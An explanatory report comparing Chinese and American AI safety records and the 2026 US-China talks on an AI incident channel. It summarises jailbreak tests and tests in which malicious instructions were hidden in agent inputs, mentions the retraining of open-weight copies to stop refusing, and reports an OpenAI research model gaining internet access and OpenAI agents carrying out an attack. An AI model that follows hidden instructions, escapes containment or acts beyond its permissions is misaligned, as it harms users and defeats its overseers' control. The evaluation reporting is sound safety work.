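Transformer sets out the evidence for the first half of his thesis, including how little the AI+ Initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan mention AGI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread to many countries without any one country winning a race. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

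Chinese and American speakers may also mean different things by AGI. The usual Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could describe a widely useful tool. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think AGI would need a body.

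Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes China's emphasis on everyday uses of AI to strengths such as its large industrial base and plentiful industry-specific data. Her explanation is plausible, but it means that China's plans could change if it had more chips. Similarly, Soviet leaders passed over their first intercontinental missile because it was cumbersome, then built a better one in large numbers.

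Other evidence suggests that China is competing for the lead in AI. Its Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI as early as April 2023, and the term now appears in a five-year plan. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies seem to be withholding the weights of their best models. That fits a contest for the lead better than a policy of spreading AI as widely as possible, although the companies may simply need the revenue. The Chinese army is buying DeepSeek's models for uses that include coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that it wants military AI, which is a more modest aim than superintelligence.

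American progress has also alarmed people in China. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic gun. If officials in Beijing agreed, a race that Americans had partly imagined could become real, as the second half of Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis predicts.

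Chip purchases are a rough indication of how urgently Beijing is pursuing advanced AI. Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, while China tried to develop its own (AsiaOne). A government racing to build superintelligence would probably buy every good chip it could. Bessent was defending his administration's chip policy, and Chinese companies do want American chips. But if he was right, China is accepting slower progress in order to become less dependent on foreign chips.

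Present evidence indicates that China wants to lead in AI and that some of its companies want to build AGI, but it does not prove that the state is leading a race to superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's thesis fits the government's published plans better than it fits the companies' ambitions.

### How Chinese models behaved in tests

The best evidence for the claim that China ignores AI safety is the record of its companies. According to Anthropic's paper, in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests. None had published tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

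This count includes only published results, and a company may test its models without telling anyone. But a promise to test does little to persuade people in other countries if nobody can see the results, and the leading American companies were by then regularly publishing theirs, including results from tests for weapons risks.

The most quoted figure comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department. CAISI's testers gave the models plainly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

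CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email. It hid malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

CAISI was not neutral, since it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls and the Trump administration had told it to examine Chinese models. But DeepSeek's researchers reached a compatible conclusion in a paper on R1 published in Nature the same month. They rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an OpenAI model from May 2024, and acknowledged that jailbreaks were a risk. They considered the model much safer in DeepSeek's own service, where a separate system screens prompts and responses. People who download the model can run it without that screening.

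A model's country of origin only partly explains how easily it can be jailbroken. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on several models, using 50 harmful requests from a standard test. The attack worked every time on the original R1, a Chinese model, and 96 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. It worked only 26 per cent of the time on o1-preview, from OpenAI, which is also American.

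A more recent Chinese model, Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot, also did badly. An independent assessment published in April 2026 and cited by Anthropic found that it failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than the leading American models did. This makes it harder to attribute DeepSeek's results to one young company's mistake.

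Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish their models' weights, which makes weak safeguards harder to fix. A company can correct a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and users can train those copies to stop refusing harmful requests. Meta and OpenAI have created the same risk by publishing weights, but the leading American companies usually keep their most capable models on their own servers.

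Moonshot took more care with a later model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot published the model's weights in November.

Moonshot gave up an ability it could have kept, which is restraint in the full sense. The method also suits an open-weight model, because finding the missing knowledge and training it back in takes users more work than overriding a refusal. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent on the same test.

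### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese government limits its AI companies. Its Interim Measures have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion, as most chatbots could, the company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 explains how to run the tests. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

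A company working under this standard could still release a model that complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when CAISI used a jailbreak. The standard is for public services, which can screen questions and answers, while CAISI attacked the model itself. Many of the 31 risks are also political. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. A chatbot can do well on political questions and still help a persistent user write malicious software.

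These rules show that Beijing can make its AI companies accept limits even when the limits slow them down and cost them money. They are weaker evidence of how Beijing would handle the dangers that worry people like Dario Amodei. The Interim Measures don't cover a model until a company offers it to the Chinese public, so a company could train a very dangerous system before the rules applied.

Chinese guidance has started to cover loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI to make weapons. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a nonbinding document that a national standards body published in September 2025, discusses both.

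Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Zhipu joined American and European companies in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, including a promise to test their models for dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. It sets "red lines" for models in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

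Concordia's reports on AI safety in China are among the fullest accounts in English, but the consultancy advises companies on safety and helped write the Shanghai framework, so it has a stake in the progress it describes. Companies have made real promises but have been slow to act on them in public. If only three of the 13 leading developers published any test results in 2025, most were not showing outsiders how they had kept those promises. Anthropic acknowledges that more and more researchers in China's AI companies and policy circles are worried about safety, but thinks the companies' practices still fall short of American standards.

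### The American record

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous AI abilities, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will need if it finds them. These frameworks are more detailed than most of what Chinese companies have published, but the companies wrote them and can change them.

Some of the promises also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's reason apply to careless companies in any country, so another American company could prompt weaker limits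 as easily as a Chinese one could.

OpenAI had several failures in 2026, including the attack by its agents that helped prompt Amodei's September essay. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reports that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access.

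The same events count both for and against the company. Its safeguards failed to contain a model, but it then stopped its most advanced work for eleven days in a highly competitive industry. Sam Altman wrote that month, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Much less is public about accidents in Chinese AI laboratories. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents, monitored their models less closely, or not disclosed what they found. Counting known incidents would make OpenAI look worse than a company that hid its own, just as the Soviet germ weapons programme long looked smaller than it was because its archives were closed.

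The US federal government has mostly resisted general rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Some states have acted anyway. Since January 2026 a California law has required developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

Federal officials have still imposed limits when they wanted to. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

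### Which parts of the claim hold

The table compares the two countries. The model and chip figures are for particular companies, and the test results date from 2025.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2026 | Huawei makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia | Far ahead |
| Best models, May 2026 | Several months or more behind | Ahead |
| National rules for releasing a chatbot | Security assessment and registration for most services | Voluntary early access for the government, and compulsion in some cases |
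| Published tests for weapons risks, 2025 | None by 13 leading developers | Usual at the leading companies |
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak, CAISI | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| A limit that cost a company something | Moonshot left out material on cyberattacks | OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days |
| National law limiting how capable a model a company may train | None | None |

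Up to the spring of 2026, there was good evidence that leading Chinese companies took less care than leading American ones to prevent dangerous misuse. Moonshot's decision about Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason to check whether this is still true, but one model is not enough to reverse the conclusion. China's national rules for chatbots are stricter than anything comparable in American federal law, so the claim that China accepts no limits on AI is false. There is little evidence that either government would stop its companies from building superintelligence.

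The true part of the claim gives only limited support to the policy it is usually used to justify. If American companies skip their own tests, that does not protect an American hospital from criminals using a jailbroken Chinese model. Better defences would help, as would more thorough testing by Moonshot and DeepSeek. A supporter of racing could reply that careful companies should stay ahead of careless ones. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the American lead, but only as long as the American companies stay careful.

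Anthropic's paper itself warns that a close race could push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and could make both governments reluctant to regulate. Some of the carelessness that Americans see in Chinese companies may therefore result from racing. If so, an American effort to speed up could make it worse.

### The incident channel and the November talks

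American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president, and returned to the subject in September 2026. Earlier in 2026, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard, but by September he was negotiating with Chinese officials about how the two countries would warn each other of accidents. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held an AI dialogue, the first under their trade consultation mechanism, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

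Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. Both governments announced afterwards that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

The channel could be useful in a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents. If such agents broke into Chinese computers, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Ben Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026).

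Even a well-designed channel would carry only what each government chose to report. It could reduce the danger of an accident, but it would not reveal a secret project or show that the other side was keeping to a limit. It would therefore do little to reduce the main risk in the assurance game, which is that one side holds back while the other does not.

The two governments used different terms for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said both had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it AI in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026). When American officials now say Xi is interested in superintelligence, they may mean only that he is interested in AI.

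In public statements, Chinese leaders asked for more limits on AI than American leaders did. Xi said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control. In October his foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

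Judged by statements alone, the recklessness claim fits Washington better than Beijing, but statements are not enough to judge by. China has something to gain from joint rules, since a limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leading country more than the one behind. Its earlier proposals on autonomous weapons also sounded stricter than they were. Xi's statements are some evidence that he sees a danger, but his government has not yet offered a limit that would hold China back much.

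Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Six days later his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad. The American position was consistent, since a country can want both a lead and fewer accidents. But the timing must have looked like confirmation to Chinese officials who already suspected that talk of safety was meant to contain China.

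Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. Besides the understanding on military AI, the main result was a general statement. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what minimal meant. The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

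Reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. Such an exchange could test the claim about China better than the incident channel could. If Chinese developers showed American officials how they check their models for weapons risks, the officials would learn whether the companies that publish nothing test in private or not at all. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
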